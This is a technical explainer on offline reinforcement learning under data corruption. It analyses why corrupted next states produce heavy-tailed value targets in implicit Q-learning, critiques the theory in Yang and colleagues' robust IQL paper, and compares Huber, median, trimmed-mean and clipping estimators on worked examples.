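# Heavy-tailed value targets from corrupted transitions in offline reinforcement learning

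## Learning values from a fixed dataset, and the four kinds of corruption

Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed log of past behaviour to train a program to make decisions, without letting the program try actions itself. Each entry in the log, called a transition, records the state the system was in (s), the action it took (a), the reward that followed (r) and the state that came next (s'). Any of the four can be wrong, because sensors fail, people make mistakes, and somebody may tamper with the log. A wrong next state tends to do more damage than a wrong reward or action.

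In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (2023), presented at the ICLR conference in 2024, Yang, Zhong and colleagues corrupted each of the four elements in turn. They found that implicit Q-learning (IQL) coped fairly well with three of them but badly with wrong next states. They attributed this to heavy-tailed targets, meaning that wrong next states make some of the values IQL learns to predict far too large or too small. Wrong next states are not always the most harmful, though. Their repaired version of IQL has most trouble with wrong current states, and Xu and Chen (2025) report in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that even robust algorithms fail when current states are wrong or when several elements are wrong at once.

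### States, actions and values

The problem is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away is multiplied by about 0.37.

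Two functions keep track of how good things are under a policy. V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and following the policy after that. One equation ties them together:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (average of V(s') over the next states that P allows)

An online learner can test an uncertain estimate by taking the action and observing the result, but an offline learner cannot. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the field's standard benchmark, describes the offline setting as a static set of transitions from an unknown "behaviour policy", with no further access to the process that produced them. The learner therefore cannot check a wrong record by observing the same event again.

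### How value passes backwards

The learner has to estimate Q and V, normally with neural networks, and a network needs something to fit. It could add up the rewards that actually followed each action, but that would only measure how well the behaviour policy did. The common choice is to take the recorded reward, look up the current estimate of V at the recorded next state, discount it, and add the two:

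value target = r + γV(s')

Bootstrapping means building a target from the learner's own estimate. The target's second term drops out when a transition ends the task, but it should stay if the transition only hits a time limit. The library of offline datasets described in *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) stores the two cases separately because confusing them biases the values.

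A corridor has states A, B and C, with an exit after C. Leaving C for the exit pays 10, every other step pays 0, and γ is 0.9. All estimates start at 0, and each pass through the data uses the estimates from the pass before. After the first pass, V(C) is 10 and the other two are still 0. After the second, V(B) is 0.9 × 10 = 9. After the third, V(A) is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The reward moves back one record per pass, and only the s' entries determine which states it reaches.

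If an error in B's record changes the reward from 0 to 1, V(B) settles at 10 and V(A) at 9, so the error is 1 at B and 0.9 at A. If the error instead changes the next state from C to A, B's target becomes 0.9 × V(A) while A's target is still 0.9 × V(B). Each value then depends only on the other, and both fall to 0. A corrupted reward would have to be −9 to do as much harm. A wrong next state with a value near V(C) would have done almost nothing, so the harm depends on which state is recorded.

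Behavioural cloning avoids bootstrapping. It copies the recorded action in each recorded state and never uses r or s', so errors in those two cannot affect it. However, it can score much lower than methods that bootstrap. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) compares the two on AntMaze, a set of tasks in which a four-legged robot has to cross a maze. Behavioural cloning scored 0.0 on both datasets for the largest maze, while IQL scored 39.6 and 47.5. The gap is smaller on the regenerated data that Younis and colleagues tested (20.0 against 29.0, and 16.0 against 24.3). Still, few recorded runs in the large mazes go well from start to finish, so a learner has to join pieces of different runs, and it finds out which pieces to join by passing value back through next states.

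### IQL's three losses

The textbook target uses the highest Q-value over all actions at s'. Offline, the action with that value tends to be one that is missing from the log and whose value the network overestimates. Kostrikov and colleagues' IQL never evaluates actions outside the log. It fits three things.

The first is Q, by squared error:

minimise the mean of (r + γV(s') − Q(s, a))²

Squared error pulls Q(s, a) towards the mean of its targets. This is appropriate when the environment itself is random, because the mean averages over lucky and unlucky next states, but a wrong next state also enters the average with full weight. States in the benchmark tasks are continuous, so an exact pair (s, a) will rarely occur twice, and any averaging happens across neighbouring records.

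The second is V, by expectile regression. The τ-expectile of a set of numbers x is the value m that minimises the mean of |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², where u = x − m and 1(u < 0) equals 1 for negative u and 0 otherwise. In words, it is a squared error that charges τ for numbers above m and 1 − τ for numbers below it. Suppose the log contains two actions in some state, equally often, with Q-values 0 and 10. At τ = 0.5 the expectile is the mean, 5. At τ = 0.7 it is 7, and at τ = 0.9 it is 9. IQL fits V(s) to this upper expectile of Q(s, a) over recorded actions:

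minimise the mean of |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², with u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes more generally that a learner can improve on its data without maximising over actions the data do not support. Kostrikov and colleagues used τ = 0.7 for simulated walking and running and 0.9 for AntMaze. V and Q are separate functions because, with only one, the upper expectile would also favour lucky transitions. A state would then get a high value if chance had once led from it to a good state.

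The third is the policy, by advantage-weighted imitation:

maximise the mean of exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))) · log π(a | s)

This is weighted behavioural cloning. The advantage, Q − V, is how much better the recorded action looks than the state's general level. With β = 3, the setting used for the walking and running tasks, a record with advantage 1 gets about 20 times the weight of one with advantage 0. Kostrikov and colleagues capped the weight at 100, which also limits how much a single inflated Q-value can affect the policy. They kept two Q-networks and used the lower of the two estimates to fit V and the policy.

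The second loss trains V only on recorded states s. V(s') appears only in the target for Q, and the algorithm uses it there without correcting it. In clean data this hardly matters, because the s' of one transition is the s of the next, so V is trained on every s' except the last state of a run. A corrupted s' may not be the s of any record, and the algorithm then uses whatever value the network returns at a state where V was never trained.

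### Where each error enters

| Corrupted element | Fit of Q | Fit of V | Fit of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| State s | input | input | input |
| Action a | input | input to Q, which supplies the target | the action to imitate |
| Reward r | part of the target | only through Q | only through the weight |
| Next state s' | part of the target, by way of V(s') | only through Q | only through the weight |

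An error in s or a assigns a sound target to the wrong state-action pair, while an error in r or s' gives the right pair a bad target. The theory in Yang and colleagues' paper makes the same division, measuring corruption of rewards and next states separately from corruption of states and actions. As the corridor example showed, r and s' also differ from each other. A reward error enters the target at its own size, but a next-state error enters as the difference between two outputs of a learned function.

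Wrong actions reach the policy directly, since the policy imitates them. Even so, based on tests in which they varied the parts of IQL, Yang and colleagues credit its resilience mainly to its supervised policy step, and less to expectile regression.

In these experiments, s and s' are corrupted independently, so altering the next state in one record does not change the matching state in the next record. Whether real logs are corrupted this way depends on how they are stored. Minari stores each episode as a sequence of observations, so one corrupted observation would presumably appear twice, as s' in one transition and s in the next. Papers often call next-state corruption "dynamics corruption" or a "dynamics attack", and corruption of s "observation corruption".

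The corruption here is in the training data, and the finished policy runs in a clean environment. Much of the work on "robust" offline reinforcement learning instead trains on clean data and guards against disturbances at test time.

### Outliers, heavy tails and kurtosis

An outlier is a value far from most of the others. A heavy-tailed distribution produces outliers much more often than a normal distribution does. Writers use "heavy-tailed" loosely for any data with many outliers, but the term also has more than one strict definition. The broadest requires only that the tail shrink more slowly than any exponential. Narrower definitions require that some moment, or specifically the variance, be infinite.

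Both uses can appear in one paper. Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021), in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, use "heavy-tailed" in the abstract to explain "outlier-rich". Their formal definition is a power law, in which the probability of exceeding t falls off like t to the power −α, so moments of order α and above are infinite. Yang and colleagues also use both senses. Their plots show targets with long tails, while their theorem on the Huber loss, which is less sensitive to outliers than squared error, assumes only that the noise has a finite moment of some order 1 + ν, with ν above 0, so the variance may be infinite. A finite sample has finite moments of every order, so a long-tailed plot cannot by itself show that the strict condition holds.

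Kurtosis is the usual stand-in for α. It is the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance, and it equals 3 for a normal distribution. A set of 99 zeros and one value of 100 has a kurtosis of about 98. Changing the 100 to a million leaves the kurtosis unchanged, because the measure divides out the scale. High kurtosis therefore shows that a few values lie far out relative to the rest, but not how far out they lie in units of reward. Garg and colleagues chose it as a heuristic because α is difficult to estimate from limited data. They report its fourth root, which is about 1.31 for a normal distribution, so their numbers are not directly comparable with plain kurtosis.

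It also matters which quantity has the heavy tail. Garg and colleagues studied gradients in an online method, while Yang and colleagues studied value targets. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) accepts Yang and colleagues' account of the targets but argues that corruption also makes the policy heavy-tailed, and more so than the targets. It acknowledges that the policy's heavy tail has limited effect on offline scores, because evaluation uses the policy's most probable action.

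### The D4RL datasets and the normalised score

Most of the experiments use D4RL, which is still the default benchmark according to Younis and colleagues. Its locomotion tasks reward three simulated bodies, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, for moving forward. For the "medium" datasets, Fu and colleagues trained a policy online, stopped early, and recorded a million steps of its behavior. "Medium-replay" contains everything the learner experienced while training to that level, including its early failures. "Medium-expert" mixes equal amounts of expert and weaker data, two million steps in total.

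Yang and colleagues ran their main tests on the second version of medium-replay, reasoning that a record of a learner's progress more closely resembles real data. These datasets are fairly small. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) lists 402,000 transitions for Hopper, 302,000 for Walker2d and 202,000 for HalfCheetah, two to three times the sizes in the original D4RL paper. The behaviour in them is also poor, with average scores of about 15, 15 and 27 respectively, where an expert scores 100.

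AntMaze differs in ways that matter for next-state errors. The robot receives a reward of 1 on reaching the goal and 0 everywhere else. A planner picks waypoints and a trained walking policy follows them, often towards places other than the goal used in testing. Each dataset has a million transitions, and episodes run to 700 steps in the smallest maze and 1,000 in the others, as *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports. Away from the goal the recorded reward is the same at every step, so whatever distinguishes a good move from a bad one has to come through V(s'). (Kostrikov and colleagues subtract 1 from every AntMaze reward, which leaves that point unchanged.)

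Fu and colleagues also defined the normalised score that nearly all these papers report:

100 × (score − random score) / (expert score − random score)

A random policy scores 0 and the reference expert scores 100, though scores outside this range are possible. For AntMaze, the upper reference is an estimate of the best possible score, so the score is roughly the percentage of attempts that reach the goal.

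The meaning of a score depends on the dataset version. Kostrikov and colleagues found that first-version locomotion data generally give lower scores than second-version data, and that some earlier papers had mixed the two. On one medium-maze dataset, IQL scored 71.2 in their tests and 41.3 on Minari's regenerated copy, though the evaluation settings also differed. Minari's separate locomotion collection uses stronger experts than D4RL, with 1.34 times the return on HalfCheetah and 1.49 times on Walker2d, so a score of 100 there represents a better policy. Comparisons between clean and corrupted training are safest within one paper and one version of the data.

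## Theory: how far one wrong next state can move a value target

In the corridor, one wrong next state erased values that a wrong reward barely changed. The same comparison works for any task whose rewards have known limits. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99. The highest possible return is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ... = 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so true values lie between 0 and 100. Replacing one allowed reward with another moves the target r + γV(s') by at most 1, but replacing a next state of value 100 with one of value 0 can move it by 0.99 × 100 = 99.

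The ratio between these limits is γ/(1 − γ), so it grows as the learner gives more weight to future rewards. It is 9 at γ = 0.9 and 999 at γ = 0.999.

The ratio holds only if false rewards stay within the normal range and the task spreads its reward over many steps. In their random reward attack, Yang and colleagues drew false rewards from −30 to 30 because they had noticed that offline algorithms tend to withstand small random reward errors. If the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, such a reward can move a target by up to 31. If a task gives a reward of 1 once and then ends, no value exceeds 1, so a false reward of 1 can move a target as far as the worst next state can. The figure of 99 is also an upper bound, and where V changes smoothly, a slightly altered next state will usually move the target much less.

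### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Size is only part of the difference, because squared-error fitting averages over records. Suppose someone replaces 30% of the rewards with random draws from −30 to 30, without regard to the state or action. The draws average 0, so the mean recorded reward for any state-action pair becomes 0.7 times the true one. All values shrink by the same 30%, and the best action is still the best. What remains is random scatter, which more data would reduce. (IQL's policy does change somewhat, since the advantages shrink too and the imitation weights become more even.)

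Random noise in the next state affects the target through V, so its effect on the target may not average out to zero. For example, a walking robot's value may be highest when its body is upright and lower when it leans either way. When the robot is upright, noise in either direction lowers V(s'), so the average target decreases, and more data does not correct this. The decrease will probably be larger for some actions than for others, which can change how the actions rank.

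### Values at states the network never saw

The limit of 99 assumes that the estimate of V(s') lies between 0 and 100. True values do, but a neural network can output any number, and IQL never trains V at a corrupted s' that isn't the starting state of any record. The output there changes only as a side effect of fitting V at other states.

Yang and colleagues used ReLU networks, which compute piecewise linear functions. Beyond the data, the last linear piece continues. If V rises in a straight line from 0 to 100 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, continuing that line gives 150 at 1.5 and −50 at −0.5.

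A corrupted state can be unfamiliar without being far away. The random next-state attack in the same paper adds noise of up to one standard deviation to each coordinate separately. A walking robot's joint angles and speeds vary together, so this noise probably produces combinations that no recorded state contains, even when each value is ordinary on its own.

These outputs also feed back into training. In a simplified model, all recorded states share one value v, 30% of the targets use a corrupted next state, and the network's output at those corrupted states changes by k when v changes by 1. Each round of backups then multiplies an error in v by 0.99 × (0.7 + 0.3k). With k = 1 the factor is 0.99 and the error dies out. Once k exceeds about 1.034, the factor is above 1 and the error grows without limit. Real networks do not behave this uniformly, but outputs that change only slightly more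 than v at the corrupted states are enough to send targets well outside the range from 0 to 100.

IQL's losses do not prevent this. Theoretical work often rules it out by design. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) analyses a value-iteration method that clips every estimated Q-value to the range that the remaining steps allow, so the estimated value of a false next state can never exceed the length of the task.

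### How an error travels backwards

Errors in V pass backwards as the reward did in the corridor. Each step multiplies an error by γ, so after k steps it has been multiplied by γᵏ. At γ = 0.99, an error takes 69 steps to halve, and an error of 99 takes about 458 steps to fall below 1, the most that an in-range reward could have contributed.

Averaging shrinks errors as they propagate. If ten similar records share a Q-value and one target is off by 99, the Q-value moves by 9.9. But corruption also adds new errors at every step. If it lowers the average target by b everywhere, Q-values fall by b + γb + γ²b + ..., which is 100b when γ = 0.99. A uniform shift would do little harm by itself, because IQL's policy uses the difference Q − V and a constant cancels, so the harm comes from shifts that differ between actions.

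IQL uses the lower of its two Q-estimates, which biases its value estimates downward. Suppose the correct value is 80 and one network has it right. If the other network estimates 400, IQL uses 80, but if it estimates −400, IQL uses −400. Ordinary disagreement between the networks also causes a downward bias. If the two estimates are independent and normally distributed around the true value with standard deviation σ, the lower one is on average 0.56σ too low, and repeated backups can increase this error to 56σ.

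On clean data σ should be small, since both networks fit the same consistent targets. Outlying targets presumably make them disagree more. IQL's upper expectile acts in the opposite direction to the minimum, but its purpose is to favour better actions, not to correct the minimum's bias. Yang and colleagues attribute a collapse in IQL's learned values under next-state corruption to the minimum.

### Why squared error amplifies outliers

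For a target y and an estimate q, the squared loss (y − q)² has gradient −2(y − q) with respect to q, so the size of the gradient is proportional to the error. A target 480 away from the estimate contributes a gradient 480 times as large as a target 1 away. The estimate settles where the gradients sum to zero, which is at the mean of the targets.

Suppose ten records have nearly the same state and action, and the right target for all of them is 80. Three have corrupted next states, and the V-network's output there makes their targets −400. The mean is (7 × 80 − 3 × 400)/10 = −64. At that point each of the seven sound targets pulls upwards by 144 and each of the three false ones pulls downwards by 336, and both sides add up to 1,008. The fitted value is negative although no reward is, and it is far from all ten targets. (Their median is still 80, which is where robust estimators start.)

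Most of that damage depends on the network's output leaving its proper range. If the three false targets were 0, the lowest value that the rewards allow, the mean would be 56. If the three records had correct next states but rewards that were 1 too low, the mean would be 79.7.

These ten targets do not have heavy tails by the usual measure, kurtosis. Their kurtosis is about 1.8, below the normal distribution's 3, because three values in ten are too many to count as rare. One false target among a hundred gives a kurtosis of about 98, as before, but a false target of −400 would lower the mean only to 75.2. Kurtosis is therefore not a reliable guide to how wrong the mean is, and a comparison between kurtosis and scores has to allow for that.

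These errors affect the policy only through the advantage, Q − V. If Q for a good action falls to −64 while other actions keep V(s) near 70, the advantage is about −134. With β = 3, the record's imitation weight is then practically zero, so the policy does not learn to take the good action. If Q falls by a similar amount for all the actions recorded around s, V falls too, and the advantages are partly preserved. In either case the policy can only imitate actions that are in the log, which limits the damage. Theorem 3 in Yang and colleagues' paper makes this limit precise.

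### What Theorem 3 proves

The theorem bounds how much return IQL loses by training on corrupted data instead of clean data. It needs a measure of corruption and an assumption about coverage.

For each record i, the number ζᵢ measures corruption of the reward and next state. It is the largest gap between the clean backup (the true reward plus the expected value of the true next state) and the corrupted backup, over all actions and over every function V with values between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ). R_max is the limit on rewards, and the definition leaves out the factor γ. A separate number, ζ'ᵢ, measures corruption of states and actions. It is the largest factor by which the frequency of an action in the log differs from its probability under the behaviour policy. The total corruption level is

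ζ = the sum over all records of (2ζᵢ + log ζ'ᵢ)

The coverage assumption concerns the policy that IQL tries to imitate, which is the behaviour policy reweighted by exponentiated advantages. There has to be a number M such that this policy visits no state-action pair more than M times as often as the data do. The same must hold for the corrupted version of the policy and the corrupted data. With β = 1, the result is

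lost return ≤ √(2M) · R_max/(1 − γ)² · (√ε₁ + √ε₂) + 2R_max/(1 − γ)² · √(Mζ/N)

N is the number of records. The terms ε₁ and ε₂ measure how imperfectly the trained policies match their clean and corrupted goals, and they usually shrink as N grows.

The last term comes from corruption. An error of ζᵢ changes the logarithm of an imitation weight by at most ζᵢ, so the clean and corrupted goals can differ only by a limited ratio. Pinsker's inequality turns that limit into a bound on the difference between action probabilities, which produces the square root. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because Q-values can be that large, and the other because the effects of different choices add up over many steps.

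If ζ grows more slowly than N, the corruption term goes to zero, and in that sense IQL is robust. But in the experiments a fixed 30% of records are wrong, so ζ grows in proportion to N. If R_max = 1, γ = 0.99, the environment is deterministic and only next states are corrupted, then every altered next state has ζᵢ = 100, however small the change, because the definition allows a function V that is 100 at the true state and 0 at the false one. That gives ζ = 0.3N × 2 × 100 = 60N. Even with M = 1, its smallest possible value, the corruption term is 20,000 × √60, or about 155,000, although no policy can lose more than 100.

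The bound is uninformative even with much less corruption. The corruption term is about 446 if a single next state is altered among the 402,000 records of the Hopper medium-replay data, and about 45 if a single reward is wrong by 1.

Loose constants are common in this kind of theory, and a bound can still show how a loss scales. A more serious limit is that Yang and colleagues assume IQL has already found the optimal value function V\*, so corruption enters only through one backup from V\*. This leaves out the effects described above of bootstrapping through false records, unfamiliar states and the minimum of two networks. The paper's argument that V\* can be recovered from corrupted data relies on the Huber loss, which RIQL uses and IQL does not. Theorem 3 therefore helps explain why the imitation step is resilient, but not why next-state corruption still harms IQL despite that resilience.

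ζ'ᵢ has a further problem in tasks with continuous actions. The log contains few of the possible actions at any given state, and the rest have a frequency of 0 there, so the ratio in the definition is infinite unless the frequencies are smoothed.

The definition of ζᵢ does not support Yang and colleagues' remark that heavy-tailed targets greatly increase the ζᵢ and so make the bound very loose. ζᵢ depends on the true and false records, not on the V that the network has learned, and because the definition caps V, ζᵢ cannot exceed 100 plus the reward error. An altered next state counts as 100 whether it leaves the target almost unchanged or sends it to −400. An in-range reward error counts as 1. This difference is consistent with next-state corruption being worse, but it is not evidence that heavy tails are the reason.

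### Bounds from contamination theory

Zhang and colleagues let an adversary inspect the log and replace any fraction ε of its records with arbitrary data. They study linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. The tabular setting is a special case where d is the number of state-action pairs. They prove that, for a task of H steps, no algorithm can guarantee a loss smaller than the order of dHε.

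An adversary who may alter 1% of the log can concentrate those changes on the rarest state-action pair. With 50 pairs, at least one has no more than 2% of the data, so the adversary can corrupt half of its records. The false records are then as plausible as the true ones, so even a robust estimator cannot tell whether the pair is good.

This lower bound holds even if the adversary changes only rewards. Its factor H arises because the agent in the proof can stay in one state and collect the disputed reward at every remaining step, so the bound need not conflict with the 99-to-1 ratio. The contamination model also permits any real number as a reward, whereas clipping limits the value of a false next state, so corrupting a reward may do more damage per record than corrupting a next state.

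For the upper bounds, Zhang and colleagues replace least squares with a robust regression method. If the data cover every feature direction with strength at least ξ, the loss from corruption is of the order H³ε/ξ. This bound is informative only when ε is at most ξ, and ξ cannot exceed 1/d, where d is the number of features. At 30% corruption, the bound would therefore be uninformative with more than three features. With partial coverage, the loss scales with √ε instead of ε, and the method must know ε in advance. They also prove that, without full coverage, no algorithm can be both near-optimal on clean data and safe on corrupted data unless it knows whether its data are corrupted.

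Yang and colleagues note that their √(ζ/N) matches this √ε. Their comparison assumes that ζ is at most εN, so it leaves out the factor of 200 that each altered next state contributed in the calculation above.

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) derives a more general weakness of ordinary least squares for a single-step task. The total squared distance between the fitted and true functions can grow in proportion to the corruption level ζ, so the usual guarantee fails whenever corruption grows with the data. The paper's method gives less weight to records that are unusual relative to the rest of the log. For linear problems, the corruption term becomes dζ/n, where n is the number of episodes, and this matches a known lower bound. The method requires knowing ζ.

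Two features of their setting make it a poor guide to the benchmark experiments. They scale rewards so that an episode's total is at most 1, which gives reward errors and next-state errors the same upper bound. Their adversary also acts during data collection, so the episode continues from the false next state. The dataset then contains a transition that starts from that state, so V is trained on the kind of state where IQL has to extrapolate in the benchmarks.

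In *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026) study problems with more features than samples, where only s of the d features matter. An adversary may rewrite a fraction ε of the trajectories in full. If the data cover one good policy, the loss from corruption is of the order H³√(κsε), where κ measures how well they cover it. The estimator behind this result is intractable in general. One that needs less computation gives H³√(κs) · ε^(1/4), but the full algorithm still includes a search over sparse solutions for which no efficient method is known. At ε = 0.01, the change from √ε to ε^(1/4) raises that factor from 0.1 to about 0.32.

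| Work | What the adversary may alter | Corruption term, in the paper's own scaling, without constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | any element of a record | R_max/(1 − γ)² · √(Mζ/N) |
| Zhang and colleagues, full coverage | a fraction ε of records | H³ε/ξ |
| Zhang and colleagues, partial coverage | a fraction ε of records | H²d√(κε) |
| Ye and colleagues, linear case | rewards and next states, during collection | dζ/n |
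| Tran and colleagues, partial coverage | a fraction ε of trajectories | H³√(κsε), or H³√(κs) · ε^(1/4) |

None of these bounds separates reward corruption from next-state corruption. Zhang and colleagues come close in one step of their analysis, where they allow an altered record to shift its target by up to 2H. A wrong reward between 0 and 1 accounts for at most 1 of that shift, but they use the same 2H limit whichever element of the record is wrong.

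A small example suggests that a bound for next-state corruption alone might need an extra factor of about H. Suppose a log has 1,000 records of an action that does nothing and gives no reward, and one of them is false. If the false record has a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.001, and a learner that fits means will value repeating the action at 0.001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.1. If the false record instead has a next state worth 100, the learner will estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching that state on each try, and value repeating the action at about 9. Repetition multiplies both errors, but the error at each step is 99 times as large with the false next state. Proving that the extra factor is unavoidable would take a lower bound built on false next states, and Zhang and colleagues built theirs on false rewards.

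## Theory: estimators that resist outlying targets, and the conditions they need

The ten targets from the last section, seven at 80 and three at −400, have a mean of −64, which is the value squared error fits. The right answer is 80, and several standard estimators get close to it by limiting how far any one target can move the result. Yang and colleagues use two such limits in Robust IQL (RIQL), their modified version of IQL. RIQL fits Q with a Huber loss, and it replaces the lower of two Q-estimates with a low-ranked value from a larger ensemble. It also rescales each state coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1. Proving that these estimators work on a corrupted log is much harder than justifying them on ten numbers.

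### The Huber loss

The Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. With u = r + γV(s') − Q(s, a) and a threshold δ, RIQL minimises the mean of

u²/(2δ) if |u| ≤ δ, and |u| − δ/2 if |u| > δ

The slope of this loss is u/δ inside the threshold and 1 or −1 outside it, so a target 480 away from Q produces a gradient of the same size as a target δ away.

At δ = 1, the three false targets each pull the estimate q down with a force of 1, and the seven sound ones each pull it up with a force of 80 − q. These forces balance when 7(80 − q) = 3, so q = 79.6. At δ = 100, they balance when 7(80 − q)/100 = 3, so q = 37.1. For δ ≥ 336, every error is within the threshold, and the estimate is the plain mean again.

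More generally, suppose a share p of the targets is false and lies far to one side of the rest, which all agree. If p is below one half, the Huber estimate is off by δp/(1 − p). This error does not depend on how far away the false targets are, so targets of −400 and −4,000,000 cause the same error. If p is above one half, the estimate moves to the false targets.

If every state had the same mix of targets, with the false ones always far below the rest, repeated backups at γ = 0.99 would turn an error of 0.43 in a value of 80 into a shift of 43. Part of that shift would cancel in the advantage. Even so, a safe threshold has to be small compared with the reward per step, not just compared with the values.

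The estimate also needs a majority of uncorrupted records among those that the network averages together. If random corruption affects 30% of a log, the corrupted share will vary between neighbourhoods. Among groups of ten similar records, about 5% will have a corrupted majority and another 10% will split evenly. In a continuous task, a state-action pair may have only one record, and if its target is −400, the Huber loss is smallest at −400 too. So the loss can help only if the network cannot fit neighbouring records separately, or if training ends before the loss's small, constant gradient has moved the estimate all the way to the false target.

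### Medians, trimmed means and target clipping

As δ goes to 0, the Huber loss becomes the absolute error |u|, and the value that minimises it is the median, here 80. A 30% trimmed mean drops the three lowest and three highest of the ten targets and averages the middle four, which also gives 80. The number of targets dropped from each end has to be at least the number of corrupted targets. If only two are dropped from each end, one false target remains, and the mean of the six left is 0.

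Target clipping limits every target, before fitting, to the range that the rewards and γ allow, which here is 0 to 1/(1 − γ) = 100. It uses knowledge of the task and ignores how the targets compare with each other. Clipping moves the false targets from −400 to 0, and the mean becomes 56.

| Estimator | Three false targets at −400 | Three false targets at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −64 | 56 |
| Mean after clipping to [0, 100] | 56 | 56 |
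| Huber, δ = 100 | 37.1 | 56 |
| Huber, δ = 1 | 79.6 | 79.6 |
| Median | 80 | 80 |
| 30% trimmed mean | 80 | 80 |

Clipping removes impossible values but keeps wrong values that are possible. On these ten targets, adding clipping to the Huber loss with a threshold of 1 gives no further benefit.

When a learner bootstraps, clipping also keeps the runaway errors in the last section's simplified model from growing beyond the clipping range. This holds even in neighbourhoods where most records are false and a median would follow the false ones.

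If the range is right, clipping never moves a target further from its correct value. It can still make the average of several targets worse, because it can change errors that would have cancelled out. For example, targets of 180 and −20 average to a correct 80, but clipping them to the range 0 to 100 gives 100 and 0, which average to 50. The right range can also be hard to find. The largest recorded reward is a poor guide if rewards in the log may be false. And in a task that gives a reward of 1 once and then ends, the true range is 0 to 1, so the general formula's range of 0 to 100 would leave a false target of 99 unchanged.

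### What Lemma 5 proves

Yang and colleagues support the Huber loss with a result they number Lemma 5. They hold V fixed and ask how close the fitted Q comes to the clean backup, r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s')], where the average is over next states from the true transition function. Each recorded target equals the clean backup plus some noise ε. They assume that the noise averages zero and, as mentioned earlier, has a finite moment of order 1 + ν for some ν above 0. Then, leaving out constants,

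largest error in Q over all state-action pairs ≲ N^(−min{ν/(1+ν), 1/2})

If the variance is finite, ν is at least 1 and the error shrinks like 1/√N, as it does for an ordinary average. If ν is 0.5, the error shrinks like N^(−1/3). With the 402,000 records in the Hopper medium-replay data, these factors are about 0.0016 and 0.014.

In the proof, Yang and colleagues write the fit of Q as a linear regression. Each state-action pair has its own feature, which is 1 on that pair's records and 0 on all others, so the regression coefficients are the Q-values. They then apply a theorem from *Adaptive Huber Regression* (Sun, Zhou and Fan, 2017), citing the 2020 journal version.

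That theorem concerns responses y = ⟨x, β⟩ + ε whose noise averages zero given x and has a finite moment of order 1 + ν. Least squares is right on average in this setting, but when the noise has heavy tails it misses badly too often, because the probability of a miss falls only polynomially with its size. Sun and colleagues show that a Huber loss with a suitable threshold makes that probability fall exponentially, provided the variance is finite. For ν below 1 they get the slower rate in Lemma 5, together with a matching lower bound. In full, their bound on the error of the coefficients is

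4 · (L/c) · τ₀ · √d · (t/n)^min{ν/(1+ν), 1/2}

with probability at least 1 − (2d + 1)e^(−t). Here d is the number of coefficients, L is the largest feature value, and τ₀ is at least the scale of the noise. The constant c is a lower limit on the eigenvalues of the average of xxᵀ, so it measures how well the data cover every direction. The threshold has to be τ₀ · (n/t)^max{1/(1+ν), 1/2}, which grows with the sample.

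### Do corrupted next states meet these conditions?

Lemma 5 requires noise with mean zero around the clean backup. In the ten targets, the noise is 0 in seven and −480 in three, so it averages −144. An adversary wants one-sided errors like these. In their adversarial next-state attack, Yang and colleagues first train an agent on clean data, then search within one standard deviation of each true next state for the state that this agent values least. That should lower the targets in nearly every altered record.

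Random noise can also violate the condition, as with the upright robot, where noise in either direction lowers V(s'). The errors would average zero if V were linear across the range of the noise, but then the ordinary mean of the targets would also be correct, and squared error would suffer only from scatter. The lemma therefore covers the case where squared error is imprecise, but not the case where it converges to a wrong value such as −64.

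The condition is even stronger as Yang and colleagues print it, because it requires the noise to average zero given s, a and s'. If V is fixed and the reward is correct, those three determine the target completely, so the noise has only one possible value, which must be zero. A corrupted next state could then never change a target. They presumably meant an average given only s and a, which is what the regression theorem uses.

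The moment condition, by contrast, holds easily. Random next-state corruption adds bounded noise to a finite set of states, and a ReLU network has bounded outputs on a bounded region, so for any fixed V the noise in the targets has finite moments of every order. The targets are therefore not heavy-tailed in the strict sense of having infinite variance, and the part of the lemma that covers infinite variance is irrelevant to the benchmark experiments.

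The proof is also limited to the tabular case. The theorem requires a sample size N at least proportional to d², where d is now the number of state-action pairs. In a locomotion log nearly every record is its own pair, so d is about as large as N and no log is big enough. If any pair is missing from the log, the smallest eigenvalue is 0 and the bound does not apply. Even if the log covers all d pairs equally, c is at most 1/d and the bound grows like d^1.5. Yang and colleagues' networks share information between nearby pairs, which Lemma 5 does not cover.

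The choice of threshold matters most, because minimizing a Huber loss with a fixed threshold gives a biased estimate of the mean when the noise is skewed. Sun and colleagues bound this bias, and when the noise has finite variance, the bound is proportional to the variance divided by the threshold. They therefore let the threshold grow with the sample size so that the bias disappears. *A Statistical Learning Assessment of Huber Regression* (Feng and Wu, 2020) reaches the same conclusion by a different argument, showing that an estimator can do well on the Huber loss and still fail to learn the mean unless the threshold is tuned to the sample size and the noise.

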